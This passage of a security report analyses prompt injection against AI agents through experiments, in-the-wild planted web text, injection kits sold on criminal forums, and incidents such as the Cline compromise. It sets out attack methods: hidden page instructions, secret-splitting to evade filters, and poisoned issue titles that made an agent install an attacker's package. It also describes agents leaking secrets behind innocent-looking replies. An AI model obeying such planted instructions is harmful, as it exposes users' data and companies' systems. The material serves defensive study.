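For these products, the answers about what would have happened under different conditions are inferred from how each attack worked. Two experiments made such changes directly. One closed off channels while keeping the same model, and the other replaced the model in the same application.

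For *Silent Egress* (February 2026), four researchers at eBay built an agent on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had it summarise web pages. They put a made-up secret in its context and gave it a tool for making web requests. The pages contained instructions to send the secret to a server that the researchers ran as a stand-in for an attacker's. The researchers counted the requests that reached the server, whereas most tests of prompt injection examine the model's reply.

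The researchers hid the instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through a series of redirects, and the instructions asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%), and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages.

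In 95% of the successful attacks, the reply to the user looked innocent, which is a problem for a company that relies on checking what its assistant writes. If the agent at Tarn Pumps leaked a price list in this way, the clerk would still get a good summary. Network monitoring would reveal the leak only if the request crossed a network Tarn could see. In ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the request came from the service's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that the victim's browser and company monitoring might therefore have no trace of it.

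Splitting the secret into pieces was meant to get it past filters that look for a complete password or key. It also made the attack less reliable. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when it had to send the secret whole, but in only 185 of 240 when it had to send pieces. The paper's figures for how well splitting hides the secret are doubtful, because they put the chance of a leak at 26% in the first request but only 16% in the first three. Under the paper's own definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first, because the first three requests include the first one.

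The researchers then tested each defence in 30 runs of the simplest version of the attack, which always succeeded without a defence. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content reduced the success rate to 67%. Putting tags around the outside text made no difference, and using both measures left the rate at 57%. Allowing connections to only four sites reduced it to zero, although the agent still tried to contact the attacker in every run. Other network filters also blocked every attack, but at least one suited the test too well because it rejected addresses whose path contained the word "collect", as the attacker's did.

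This is clear evidence for the permission half of the test, under simple conditions. None of the four permitted sites forwarded requests elsewhere. Microsoft's approved list included a site that did, and EchoLeak used it to get through. The eBay researchers acknowledge that attackers can misuse trusted sites this way. They also say they favoured the attacker by using a minimal system prompt and placing the secret in the context beforehand, so the 88% is not an estimate for any commercial assistant.

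*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) reports large differences between models, but its results do not support the suspicion that larger models could be more vulnerable. The reasoning was that a model that follows instructions more reliably might also follow the attacker's.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built a concert website, TicketOracle, with a chatbot that could fetch any web address. The computer that ran the site also ran an administrative service that could list and delete users. The service accepted requests without a password, but only from that computer, so the chatbot could contact it and a visitor could not. Getting a server to make a request that the attacker cannot make is called server-side request forgery, and it is much older than language models.

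In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian tried five attacks on a chatbot, ten times each on each of seven models. In four of them, a visitor gave the chatbot the exact address to use and asked it to check for services on the computer, read user records, delete something, or delete something through an address that returned an empty page. In the fifth, the instruction was planted in a concert review, which the chatbot read when someone else asked about the concert. The researchers tested the planted review with an ordinary system prompt and again with a stricter one that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others.

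| Model | Four direct attacks, ordinary prompt (out of 40) | Planted review, ordinary prompt (out of 10) | Planted review, stricter prompt (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The direct attacks succeeded in 143 of 280 attempts, or 51%, but the success rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. The application was identical throughout, so the differences must come mainly from the models. DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Coder did almost everything a visitor asked but never followed the instructions in the review. A company could not have predicted from the direct attacks how either model would handle text planted by a third party.

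The ten attempts at each attack took place in one conversation, so they were not independent. Claude Opus 4.6's refusals became shorter and firmer as the requests continued, and a model that had complied once may have been more likely to comply again. An attack that failed in all ten related attempts could still work occasionally.

The stricter prompt stopped every direct attack on every model, even though the list of permitted addresses was only text for the model to read and no code enforced it. With the planted review, however, successful attacks on Llama rose from six to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the stricter prompt amplified the attack on that model. But they had also added text to the review for this version, including a false announcement that the internal address was now permitted, and that text may explain the increase.

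They argue that the model usually carries the attacker's influence to a flaw it did not create. TicketOracle fits that description, because no visitor could have made the chatbot fetch the user records if the website's own code had built each address from a concert number. They also describe a documented case in which a shop's chatbot gave out other customers' email and delivery addresses to anyone who supplied an order number. The numbers followed a predictable pattern, and the system behind the chatbot never checked who was asking. In both applications, the company's choice of model could still affect whether an attack succeeded.

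### Reaching other machines

No injected agent got into a second computer on a company's internal network in any of the four product attacks or either experiment. TicketOracle came fairly close. Its chatbot reached a service that was closed to visitors, but that service was on the same computer. An agent with the same tool could also contact other computers if the network let its server connect to them and they didn't require a password. The experiment assumed both conditions for the administrative service. It also assumed that the attacker could guess the service's address, which is realistic where developers use common names.

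An injection can also reach a program that the attacker cannot contact directly. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a flaw that Snyk Labs, a security research group, demonstrated in a tool server for managing Amazon's cloud. The server ran on a developer's own machine, where outsiders could not reach it. A poisoned file in a code repository could make the developer's assistant add an extra command to its next request, and the server would run it. If the server held credentials for the company's cloud account, the attacker might get from the developer's machine to data in that account, though the demonstration did not include this step.

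In *AI agents as attack pivots*, Schneider calls attacks like the one in Orca's scenario "agent-mediated lateral movement." In these attacks, the attacker never touches the credentials and depends on the agent at every step.

An attack called AgentCorruption removed that dependence. Zenity Labs, the research group of an AI security company, published it in October 2026. It targeted Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies run their AI agents. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *AgentCorruption* that anyone who could chat with one public agent could obtain its Amazon credentials with a single message. Those credentials gave access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, including its source code, private conversations, memory and stored keys.

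The first step was another server-side request forgery. Machines in Amazon's cloud can get temporary credentials from an internal address. According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), Zenity got an agent with a web tool to fetch that address and reveal the result. The attacker could then use the credentials without the agent. They came with a default role, a set of permissions that allowed reading, changing and deleting the other agents. Unit 42, the research group of security company Palo Alto Networks, separately found that Amazon's starter toolkit for AgentCore created roles with privileges across the whole account.

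This demonstration reached the fifth level, access to other systems in the network, if a company's cloud account counts as part of its network. It was also lateral movement in the conventional sense, because the attacker took credentials from one system and used them on others. None of the outcomes listed in the review of 36 promptware cases went that far. The attacker needed the model only to get the credentials. Cornelißen notes that the rest followed a pattern cloud security teams have known for years.

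The attack required that the agent could fetch its own credentials and that those credentials gave far more access than its work needed. The attacker used them through Amazon's own management interface, which required no connection between agents, so separating the agents' machines from one another would not have helped much. Blocking the internal address would have stopped the attack at the first step, and a role with narrower permissions would have limited the damage to one agent.

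The model half of the test is harder to apply because the attacker was an ordinary user who asked an agent with a web tool to fetch a web address. A model that ignored only instructions hidden in documents might still have complied. To refuse, it would have had to recognise that this address was dangerous.

Amazon does not consider AgentCorruption a vulnerability, but the integration has changed in two ways. The first step of the attack has been harder since February 2026, and Zenity found that Amazon had reduced the default role's permissions at some point between June and the end of September. The demonstration did not reach office computers or servers outside AgentCore, and it did not go beyond the account and region. A company that ran its public agent in a separate Amazon account would have kept its other agents out of reach of these credentials.

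## What attackers have been seen doing

The attacks described so far were researchers' demonstrations. Criminals have no reason to publish theirs, so evidence about real attackers comes mostly from text they have left on public web pages and from investigations of break-ins. Planted text shows only that somebody tried an injection, while an investigation can sometimes establish whether it worked and what the attacker gained.

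### Text planted on the open web

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages every month. Software first picked out pages with familiar injection phrases such as "if you are an AI". Most of these matches were harmless, often articles explaining prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to classify each text by its purpose and by whether it looked out of place on the page. People then checked the results.

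Most of the real injections were pranks, experiments or attempts to influence summaries. Some website owners hid joke instructions for assistants to change their tone, and some businesses told assistants to recommend them over competitors. Others tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data, and several pages with instructions to delete all the files on the user's machine. It thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work, and it saw no significant use of the more advanced data-theft prompts that researchers had published in 2025.

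The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600. The archive also leaves out most social media, and a search for known phrases misses unusual wording. For a company like Tarn Pumps, a bigger limitation is that the archive contains no private email, so even a perfect scan would not find the quotation with white text that the purchasing clerk received.

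Unit 42 reported its own findings in March 2026, with 12 examples from live websites. The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make the model produce irrelevant output. One page included an instruction to write the word "cabbage" five million times. Another 14.2% aimed to destroy data, which Unit 42 rates as critical. But Unit 42 based its ratings on the attacker's intent, because it had little information about which injections succeed. One of the "critical" examples is a hidden instruction to delete the model's database, which would have no effect on an assistant without database access.

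The most determined attempt was on a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden injections meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. They used zero-size text, invisible characters, several languages and encoded instructions that the page decoded only after loading. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad-checking system. A success would have reached only the first level, altered text, though people who bought the glasses would have lost money.

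The security company Forcepoint described ten more sites in April 2026. One of them, which tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal, is also among Unit 42's examples. Another asks for a secret API key but also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle, so the page may be part of a game.

Sewani writes in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* that every case ends with an agent carrying out a real action. But Forcepoint's evidence is only the text on the pages, and it does not identify any agent that followed the instructions. The news article *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants*, from Hackread, reported that one site had "tricked an AI agent" into opening a private administration page, but Sewani describes this as an attempt.

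Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the Google and Forcepoint findings and notes that neither team found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Sewani suspects organised tooling because several sites share a template, but website owners copying a joke from one another would also explain that.

Reports from later in 2026 describe more varied uses. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) says that in July the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In September, *Russia-Aligned UAC-0099 Plants Nuclear Weapon Prompt in Malware to Disrupt AI Analysis* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that a hacking group had put an injection inside a malicious script to disrupt the AI tools that defenders use to examine suspicious code. This may help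 malware escape notice, much as in Thacker's example of the AI analyst that reads security logs, but the malware still has to reach the victim some other way.

A supplier can plant injections too. In December a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool sometimes returned English text addressed to AI agents instead of the normal result. The text asked for the computer's login name, the user's email address and the agent's instructions. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop. There is no evidence that any agent handed over the information. The text appears to have come from Alibaba's servers, so a rule that trusts replies from known suppliers would have let it through.

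### Injection tools for sale

Criminals have also started to sell tools for making injections. *Notes from Underground*, published by the email security company Proofpoint in July 2026, describes advertisements for them on closed criminal forums. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month, and the tools generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations or web pages with hidden instructions.

The email generator uses white text on a white background, as in the attack on Tarn's clerk. A sample PDF looks like an ordinary non-disclosure agreement but contains an instruction to stop everything and send all Excel files to an email address. The file passed the malware scanners on VirusTotal because that line was its only malicious content. Proofpoint was unsure whether an agent would process the line, given its position in the file. The calendar tool may be more practical, because the invitation appears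 in the victim's calendar before the victim accepts it. The invitation contains hidden instructions for the assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the prompt.

Proofpoint calls these techniques experimental and identifies no victims. It suspects that criminals have been slow to attack AI systems because deceiving people still works so well. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) likewise said in November that Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using the techniques widely. The advertisements are good evidence that somebody expects a market for injections, but much weaker evidence that the products work. They also suggest that future attackers may not need to know much about language models.

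### The Cline compromise

The best-documented case of injection leading to a real compromise involves Cline, an AI coding tool. On 17 February 2026 somebody published an unauthorised version of its command-line program on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. Anyone who installed that version also got OpenClaw, the personal assistant, without asking for it.

Two months earlier, Cline had set up Anthropic's Claude to sort the bug reports, or "issues", that people posted on its GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run commands while handling it. The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger and reported it to Cline on 1 January. After getting no reply for more than five weeks, Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, published the details. An attack would go like this:

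1. **The attacker opens an issue.** The title tells Claude to install a helper package before it continues.
2. **Claude installs the package.** The package runs the attacker's script during installation, before Claude can inspect it.
3. **The script poisons a shared cache.** It adds more than 10 gigabytes of junk, which makes GitHub delete the genuine entries, and then puts its own in their place.
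4. **The nightly release job loads the poisoned files.** They run the attacker's code in a job that holds the tokens for publishing new versions.
5. **The attacker uses a stolen token.** The registry accepts the new version because the token is valid.

Cline removed the issue-sorting job within 30 minutes of Khan's post and began replacing its tokens. But according to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), its staff deleted the wrong npm token. The exposed one stayed active, and someone used it eight days later.

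It is harder to prove that the person who published the package followed all five steps. Cline confirms the flaw and the misuse of the token, but describes the steps in between as things an attacker could do. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly jobs from 31 January to 3 February, which looked like the work of a cache-poisoning tool Khan had written and released. At the time, Khan thought the issue-sorting job was the most obvious way in but could not be sure.

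Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, then found the missing issue. Someone had opened it on 28 January, closed it about five minutes later and changed its title to "user error". The issue had disappeared from GitHub, but a public archive of GitHub activity still had the original title, which was an instruction for Claude to install a package from the attacker's copy of the code. The package would have downloaded and run another script.

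The dates are consistent with injection, since the injected issue came first, the failures in the nightly jobs began three days later, and the stolen token turned up in February. None of the three accounts includes a log of Claude running the command in Cline's own repository. Khan's tests make it likely that it did, because Claude ran a similar command every time on a copy of the repository. Injection was therefore very probably the first step, although another attacker could have got the token some other way.

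Bargury concludes that the account behind the attack probably belonged to a bug hunter and that the package was a demonstration. Khan had tested the attack in a public repository, and Bargury thinks the attacker copied it from there. A day earlier, the same account had attacked a test repository where the software company New Relic invited bug hunters to look for flaws. That attack put shell commands in the name of a code branch and involved no language model.

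The Cline package that installed OpenClaw was available for about eight hours, and the security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no malicious code in the package and no theft of user data, but an attacker could have replaced OpenClaw with a program that steals passwords.

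The attack needed both the model and its permissions. If Claude had ignored the title, the package would not have installed. If Claude had been unable to run commands, the title could have changed only what it wrote about the issue. Without the shared cache, the attacker would have been stuck in a temporary environment whose only directly exposed secret was a key for using Anthropic's models. Cline's own explanation is close to Thacker's argument. Cline describes giving a model command access while it reads strangers' text as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

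### Nx and Amazon Q, where the access came first

Six months before the Cline incident, attackers compromised Nx, a set of tools for building software, in a very similar way. They too put instructions in a title that a stranger could write, in this case the title of a pull request (a proposed change to the code). But an ordinary script read this title and inserted it into a shell command without making it safe, so the shell ran the attackers' commands.

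*S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025) gives Nx's account of what followed. The commands obtained a GitHub token with write access to the repository. The attackers used it to replace a script in the publishing job with one that sent them the npm token. On 26 August 2025 they published malicious versions of several packages, which stayed available for four hours.

The malware searched each computer for sensitive data and uploaded the results to public GitHub pages. It also tried to use AI tools already on the computer, such as Claude and Gemini. Researchers at the security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files among the leaked data, according to BeyondMachines.

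The Nx attackers prompted AI tools to steal credentials, but they did not use those tools to get in. Their malware was already running with the user's permissions when it wrote its prompts, so the attack had reached the fourth level before any model took part. If a model had refused to help, the search might have been less thorough. The refusal would not have protected the npm token, which the attackers had stolen before they released the malware, or stopped the malware's own script, which collected credentials and sent them out, as The Hacker News (2025) describes.

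The Amazon Q incident of July 2025 is another case where the attacker had access before writing a prompt. Amazon Q is a coding assistant with an open-source extension for the VS Code editor. One of the extension's build systems had a GitHub token with more permissions than it needed. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the attacker used this token to add malicious code to the extension, and Amazon then released that code by mistake.

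The code contained instructions for an AI agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). The code ran when the extension started and tried to pass the instructions to Amazon Q's command-line tool, but a syntax error made the call fail, as Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* records. AWS found no changes to customers' systems.

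Even if the code had worked, this would have been an unusual injection, because the attacker's program was already running inside the editor on the developer's computer and could have tried to delete the files itself. The attacker got in through the over-powerful token, and the prompt was meant to cause damage afterward.

Attackers can also compromise AI software without using a prompt. In June 2026 a North Korean group added a malicious dependency to at least 131 packages belonging to Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group contacted a Mastra employee on LinkedIn, arranged a video call and talked them into clicking a link.

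| Incident | How the attacker got in | What the model did | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | A token with too many permissions | Nothing, because the call to it failed | Code released to users, without the intended damage |
| Nx, August 2025 | Shell commands in a pull request's title | Malware tried to use it to find secrets | Stolen credentials and files |
| Cline, February 2026 | Very probably an injected issue title | Very probably installed the attacker's package | A publishing token, then an unwanted program on users' machines |
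| Mastra, June 2026 | A deceived employee | No reported part | A malicious dependency in at least 131 packages |

The Nx and Cline attacks both turned a stranger's title into commands in an automated job. Nx could fix its flaw by handling the title safely, a well-understood repair. Cline had no equivalent way to make an issue title safe for a model to read, so it removed the job. But the ordinary flaw in Nx was at least as useful to attackers as the prompt injection in Cline, and it led to much more damage.

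### The figure of more than 90 organisations

In February 2026 the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced that attackers had injected malicious prompts into AI tools "at more than 90 organizations". This does not establish that there were more than 90 break-ins by prompt injection, or that Cline was one case among many.

The announcement's more detailed wording is narrower, describing attackers who exploited legitimate AI tools by injecting prompts "to generate commands for stealing credentials and cryptocurrency". This explains what the attackers used the tools for but not how they reached them. The foreword to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) similarly refers to prompts that generated unauthorised commands.

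The Nx malware would fit this description. It prompted AI tools on machines where it was already running, and the data it exposed included credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. CrowdStrike's announcement does not name the incidents behind its figure, so it is unclear whether Nx accounts for some of it. The figure also counts organisations rather than separate attacks, and one malicious package can reach dozens of organisations in a few hours.

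CrowdStrike's count of 90 organisations is evidence that attackers prompt other people's AI tools during real attacks, but it does not show that any of those organisations lost control of a system because its assistant read a hostile email or web page.

### When the attacker brings the AI

In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, the hackers jailbroke their own copy of Claude Code. The campaign could have gone ahead in the same way even if the victims' models had ignored every injected instruction. It is therefore not evidence of prompt injection, though it is easy to mistake for it because it involved a jailbreak and an AI agent.

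The distinction is less clear when the victim is an AI company. In late October and early November 2026, an autonomous agent attacked the AI search company Perplexity. According to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026), the agent used more than 40 disposable accounts and at one point sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. It guessed the addresses of internal services and searched online storage for files of passwords.

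The agent also tried to make Perplexity's link-fetching features open the internal address that gives out Amazon credentials. It was testing the fetching software for an ordinary request-forgery flaw, and it failed because the software checked where each connection was actually going. Related attacks did obtain cloud credentials at two other companies. In AgentCorruption, the attacker asked a model to fetch the same kind of internal address, but none of the methods Perplexity described required its models to follow a planted instruction.

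Attackers may also want access to a company's AI simply to use it. The agent that attacked Perplexity was looking for credentials that would let its operator use advanced models at somebody else's expense. In August 2026 CrowdStrike reported an abuse campaign that sent nearly 200,000 requests to AI models in two minutes. Someone with a stolen key can do this without prompt injection.

These cases matter to a company's security team because an attacker with a capable agent can test far more accounts and addresses than a person could. But they are little evidence of whether an attacker could get in through the company's own assistant. Tarn, for example, could face the same attack even if it switched off its mail assistant.

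### How far injection has taken a real attacker

Cline is the only one of these incidents in which the evidence points to injection as the first step. The attack probably reached the fourth level when Claude ran the attacker's script. It reached the fifth when the attacker moved from the issue-sorting job to the release job and took that job's tokens, if a company's build systems on GitHub count as part of its network. There is no sign that the attacker got into Cline's office computers or staff accounts, and Cline found no unauthorised changes to its source code.

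The Cline attack shows that prompt injection can affect more than what a model says, but it is weak evidence that injection has become a common way into company networks. The attacker was probably a bug hunter copying a researcher's test, Cline had given a public-facing agent command-line access, and the final step depended on Cline deleting the wrong token.

The evidence for the second and third levels is weaker still, even though most office assistants could reach them. The web scans found people asking agents to leak data or send money, and Proofpoint found people selling tools to do this. None identified a company that had lost data or money as a result.

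Some attacks may have succeeded without anyone noticing, because an agent can leak a secret and still give the user an innocent-looking reply, as it usually did in the eBay researchers' experiment. Investigators of the Cline attack had an unusual advantage because the injected text was public and an archive kept it after it vanished from GitHub. No outsider archives Tarn's email. Unless Tarn records what its assistant reads and which tools it uses, its staff might learn that a competitor has the price list and never connect the leak to a quotation the clerk asked the assistant to summarise.

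## How prompt injection compares with other ways into company networks

Comparing prompt injection with other ways into company networks takes more than a single case such as the Cline attack. Companies that investigate break-ins, or compile others' records of them, publish yearly figures on how attackers first got in. Two of the largest reports for 2026 mostly agree on the main routes, and neither lists prompt injection among them.

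### The routes attackers used

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* combines records from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, law enforcement and cyber insurers. It covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. An incident counts as a breach only if someone has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised party.

Verizon identified the entry routes for 19,905 breaches, excluding employees' mistakes and deliberate misuse. Attackers exploited software flaws in 31% of them and abused credentials in 13%. Credential abuse was the most common route a year earlier, at 22%, but part of the fall is because Verizon now counts pretexting separately. In pretexting, an attacker talks a victim into something during a live exchange. Without that change in counting, credential abuse would have been 16%.

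*M-Trends 2026* covers break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during 2025. Where investigators could identify the route in, 32% of intrusions began with an exploit and 11% with voice phishing. In one long-running campaign, callers pretended to be employees and asked the help desk to reset their passwords. Mandiant's staff spent more than 500,000 hours on these investigations, but that figure doesn't show how many cases each percentage is based on.

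| Route | Verizon, all breaches except errors and misuse | Mandiant, all investigations | Mandiant, cloud investigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Abused or stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
| Phishing messages | 16% | 6% (email only) | 15% (email only) |
| Deception in a live exchange | 6% | 11% (voice only) | 23% (voice only) |
| Access another attacker already had | Not given | 10% | Not given |
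| Malicious or compromised websites | Not given | 8% | Not given |
| Insiders | Left out | 6% | 14% |
| A compromised supplier | Counted separately | 5% | 17% |
| Everything else | About 34% | 13% | 9% |

Mandiant's "everything else" includes poisoned software packages, password guessing, SQL injection and ClickFix, a trick that uses a fake web page to get someone to paste a harmful command into their own computer.

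Mandiant's separate section on AI is more informative than the table's lack of a row for prompt injection, because the investigators could have described an injection there even without a category for it. They describe attackers who used AI-themed lures, stole credentials for AI applications, targeted companies that develop AI, and ran AI tools already on victims' machines. They do not describe an outsider using prompt injection to take over a company's assistant.

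*M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), mentions prompt injection only as something Mandiant's own testers try on clients. Kutscher writes that Mandiant did not consider 2025 "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI", and attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. That judgement is mostly about attackers who use AI, so it is only indirect evidence about prompt injection.

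Attackers who use AI also tend to use it for familiar methods. Verizon and Anthropic analysed 793 attackers whom Anthropic had caught misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Among the break-in techniques they used AI for, 44% were phishing and 32% were the exploitation of software flaws. The analysis sorted their activity using MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue of known methods, so it could not reveal a new one.

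The ordinary routes are also cheap. Verizon found that brokers who break into companies and sell the access typically charged about $700 for an ordinary user's account and about $1,300 for an administrator's. The prompt injection tools that Proofpoint found on criminal forums start at about $150 a month, but they only let the buyer attempt an attack, while the brokers sell access that already exists. Unpatched software is easy to find too. Companies had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws in their systems that are on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the median time to do so was 43 days. An attacker who wants to get into Tarn's network therefore has little reason to depend on how its assistant will process an email. An attacker who only wants the price list might have more reason to try prompt injection.

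### What IBM's survey adds

IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) summarises a yearly study of what breaches cost, including those involving prompt injection. IBM and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, studied 602 organisations that had suffered a breach. Roughly one in five, or about 120, reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. Incidents involving prompt injection cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. The only type of AI incident that cost more, at $6.07 million, was model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct its private training data.

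The one-in-five figure describes what the attackers hit, not how they got in, so it doesn't conflict with the absence of injection from the other two reports. If an attacker used a stolen key to enter an AI application, IBM would count it as an attack on AI, while Verizon would count it as credential abuse. IBM found that the root causes of AI incidents often included compromised connections to other software, vulnerable applications and badly configured cloud services. It also reports a 56% rise in "AI-driven attacks", but those are attacks that criminals carried out with AI.

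Mandiant's investigators examine the victim's systems and reach their own conclusion about how the attacker got in, whereas survey respondents describe their own organisation's breach. Respondents may know about costs that an outside investigator doesn't see, such as lost customers, but they may be wrong about how the attacker got in. They may also disagree with one another about what counts as prompt injection, because the term has no agreed definition.

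Loose labelling could make prompt injection look more common than it is. It is less likely to explain the high average cost, because a chatbot tricked into saying something rude costs a company very little, so counting such cases would lower the average.

A small sample is a better explanation for the $900,000 gap between the average cost of injection incidents and that of breaches in general. IBM's summary doesn't give the number of injection incidents behind the $5.89 million average, but there can't have been many if only about 120 organisations reported any attack on AI. If there were 20, a single breach that cost $20 million instead of $5 million would raise the average by $750,000, which is most of the gap. The average also covers the whole cost of each breach, so if an injection did damage because the application had far too much access, the figure includes the cost of both problems.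 A high cost per incident also doesn't show how often such incidents happen.

IBM found that only 40% of all the organisations it studied used access controls on their AI models and data, so 60% did not. If the 92% figure refers to the same controls, about 52% of the organisations that reported no attack on AI also lacked them. This large gap fits the view that permissions matter, but some organisations may have discovered that their controls were inadequate only because they investigated after an attack.

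IBM, Verizon and Mandiant all sell security products or services, so none of them is a disinterested source. IBM's summary ends by advertising its products for protecting company data. Verizon and Mandiant had as much to gain as IBM from announcing a new kind of threat, but they didn't report one.

### AI products breached by ordinary means

The largest of these breaches involved Drift, an AI agent from the sales software company Salesloft that chats with visitors to business websites. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they keep customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one online service use another on a customer's behalf without a password. Verizon reports that in August 2025, attackers used stolen Drift tokens to get into the Salesforce accounts of many companies, including Google and Zscaler, and copy their data.

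Mandiant describes what appears to be the same campaign, without naming the supplier. It says the attackers also downloaded their victims' code repositories and found more keys and passwords in them. The attackers had therefore reached the fifth level, access to other systems, at companies that may have made no mistake other than connecting a chatbot.

Salesforce accepted the attackers' tokens because they were valid, so the theft would have succeeded even if Drift's chatbot had been immune to prompt injection. Limiting what each token could read would have reduced the damage. Verizon thinks that many of the cloud breaches involving suppliers in 2025 resulted from weak authentication, credentials that nobody had replaced, or excessive permissions.

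Mandiant also investigated a poisoned npm package that installed malware called QUIETVAULT. Like the Nx malware, it prompted any AI command-line tools on the computer to search for files, and it copied GitHub and npm tokens to a public repository. Mandiant doesn't name the package, so this may be the Nx attack. Either way, the attacker's code was running before any model received a prompt. The stolen tokens could then have opened the victim's code repositories or let the attacker publish more poisoned packages.

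In these two cases, the attackers went after data and credentials near an AI product. The 2026 attacks on LiteLLM and Mastra hit software that developers use to build AI applications. A company that installed one of the poisoned packages could have been compromised even if its own assistant never processed text written by outsiders.

Verizon's account of the Drift breach treats it as a supplier problem and doesn't identify Drift as an AI product, so someone searching breach reports for attacks on AI could easily miss it. They could miss prompt injections for the same reason.

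### How breach reports could miss injections

One reason is how investigators classify intrusions. Mandiant counts an entry as an exploit only if the software flaw has a CVE number. The 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot has one, so an attack that used it could appear under exploits. A private assistant with too many permissions has no CVE number, so Mandiant would have to put an attack on it in another category.

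Suppose an outsider gets Tarn's assistant to forward a password-reset email and then logs in as the clerk. If the login is the first sign investigators find, the case fits Mandiant's description of stolen credentials. If the outsider passes the access on to a ransomware gang, the gang's intrusion counts as a prior compromise. Both labels would be accurate, but they would leave out the assistant's role.

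This could hide a modest number of injections but is unlikely to hide a leading route. Mandiant's named categories leave only 13% of all its cases unexplained, and only 9% of its cloud cases, which most resemble an attack on an office assistant. For injection to be about as common a way in as software flaws, investigators would have had to repeatedly mistake it for something else.

Verizon's figures leave more room for prompt injection. The four entry routes it names add up to about 66% of breaches, so if they don't overlap, nearly 6,800 breaches began in some other way or in a way nobody established. In a separate count of what attackers did at any stage, "other" ranks second to ransomware. Verizon says this category "isn't hiding anything exotic" and consists of hacking and malware that it had too little information to classify. That also means it can't rule out that some of those cases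 involved prompt injection.

Poor records are another problem, because many companies delete their logs after 90 days. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intruders using BRICKSTORM, a stealthy program, stayed for an average of 393 days, by which time the evidence of how they got in was gone. Such cases are unusual, though. Half of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated were discovered within 14 days, when ordinary logs should still have existed.

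The more serious gap is that ordinary logs may not record what an assistant read. This matters most for injections that only leak a document. An injection that runs a program on a company server leaves the same traces as other malware, and investigators can look into what started the program. Missing records could therefore explain why nobody has counted thefts through office assistants, but they are a much weaker explanation for the lack of injections among intrusions that spread through a network.

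The way breaches become known adds to this difference. Ransomware appeared in 48% of Verizon's breaches, but Verizon warns that it may be overrepresented because so many examples are available. Ransomware gangs announce themselves to their victims and often to the public, and in 14% of Mandiant's cases the organisation first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. Someone who quietly takes Tarn's price list has no reason to tell anyone. This bias lowers the share of every kind of silent theft, including theft that uses stolen passwords, so it can't explain why injection in particular is missing.

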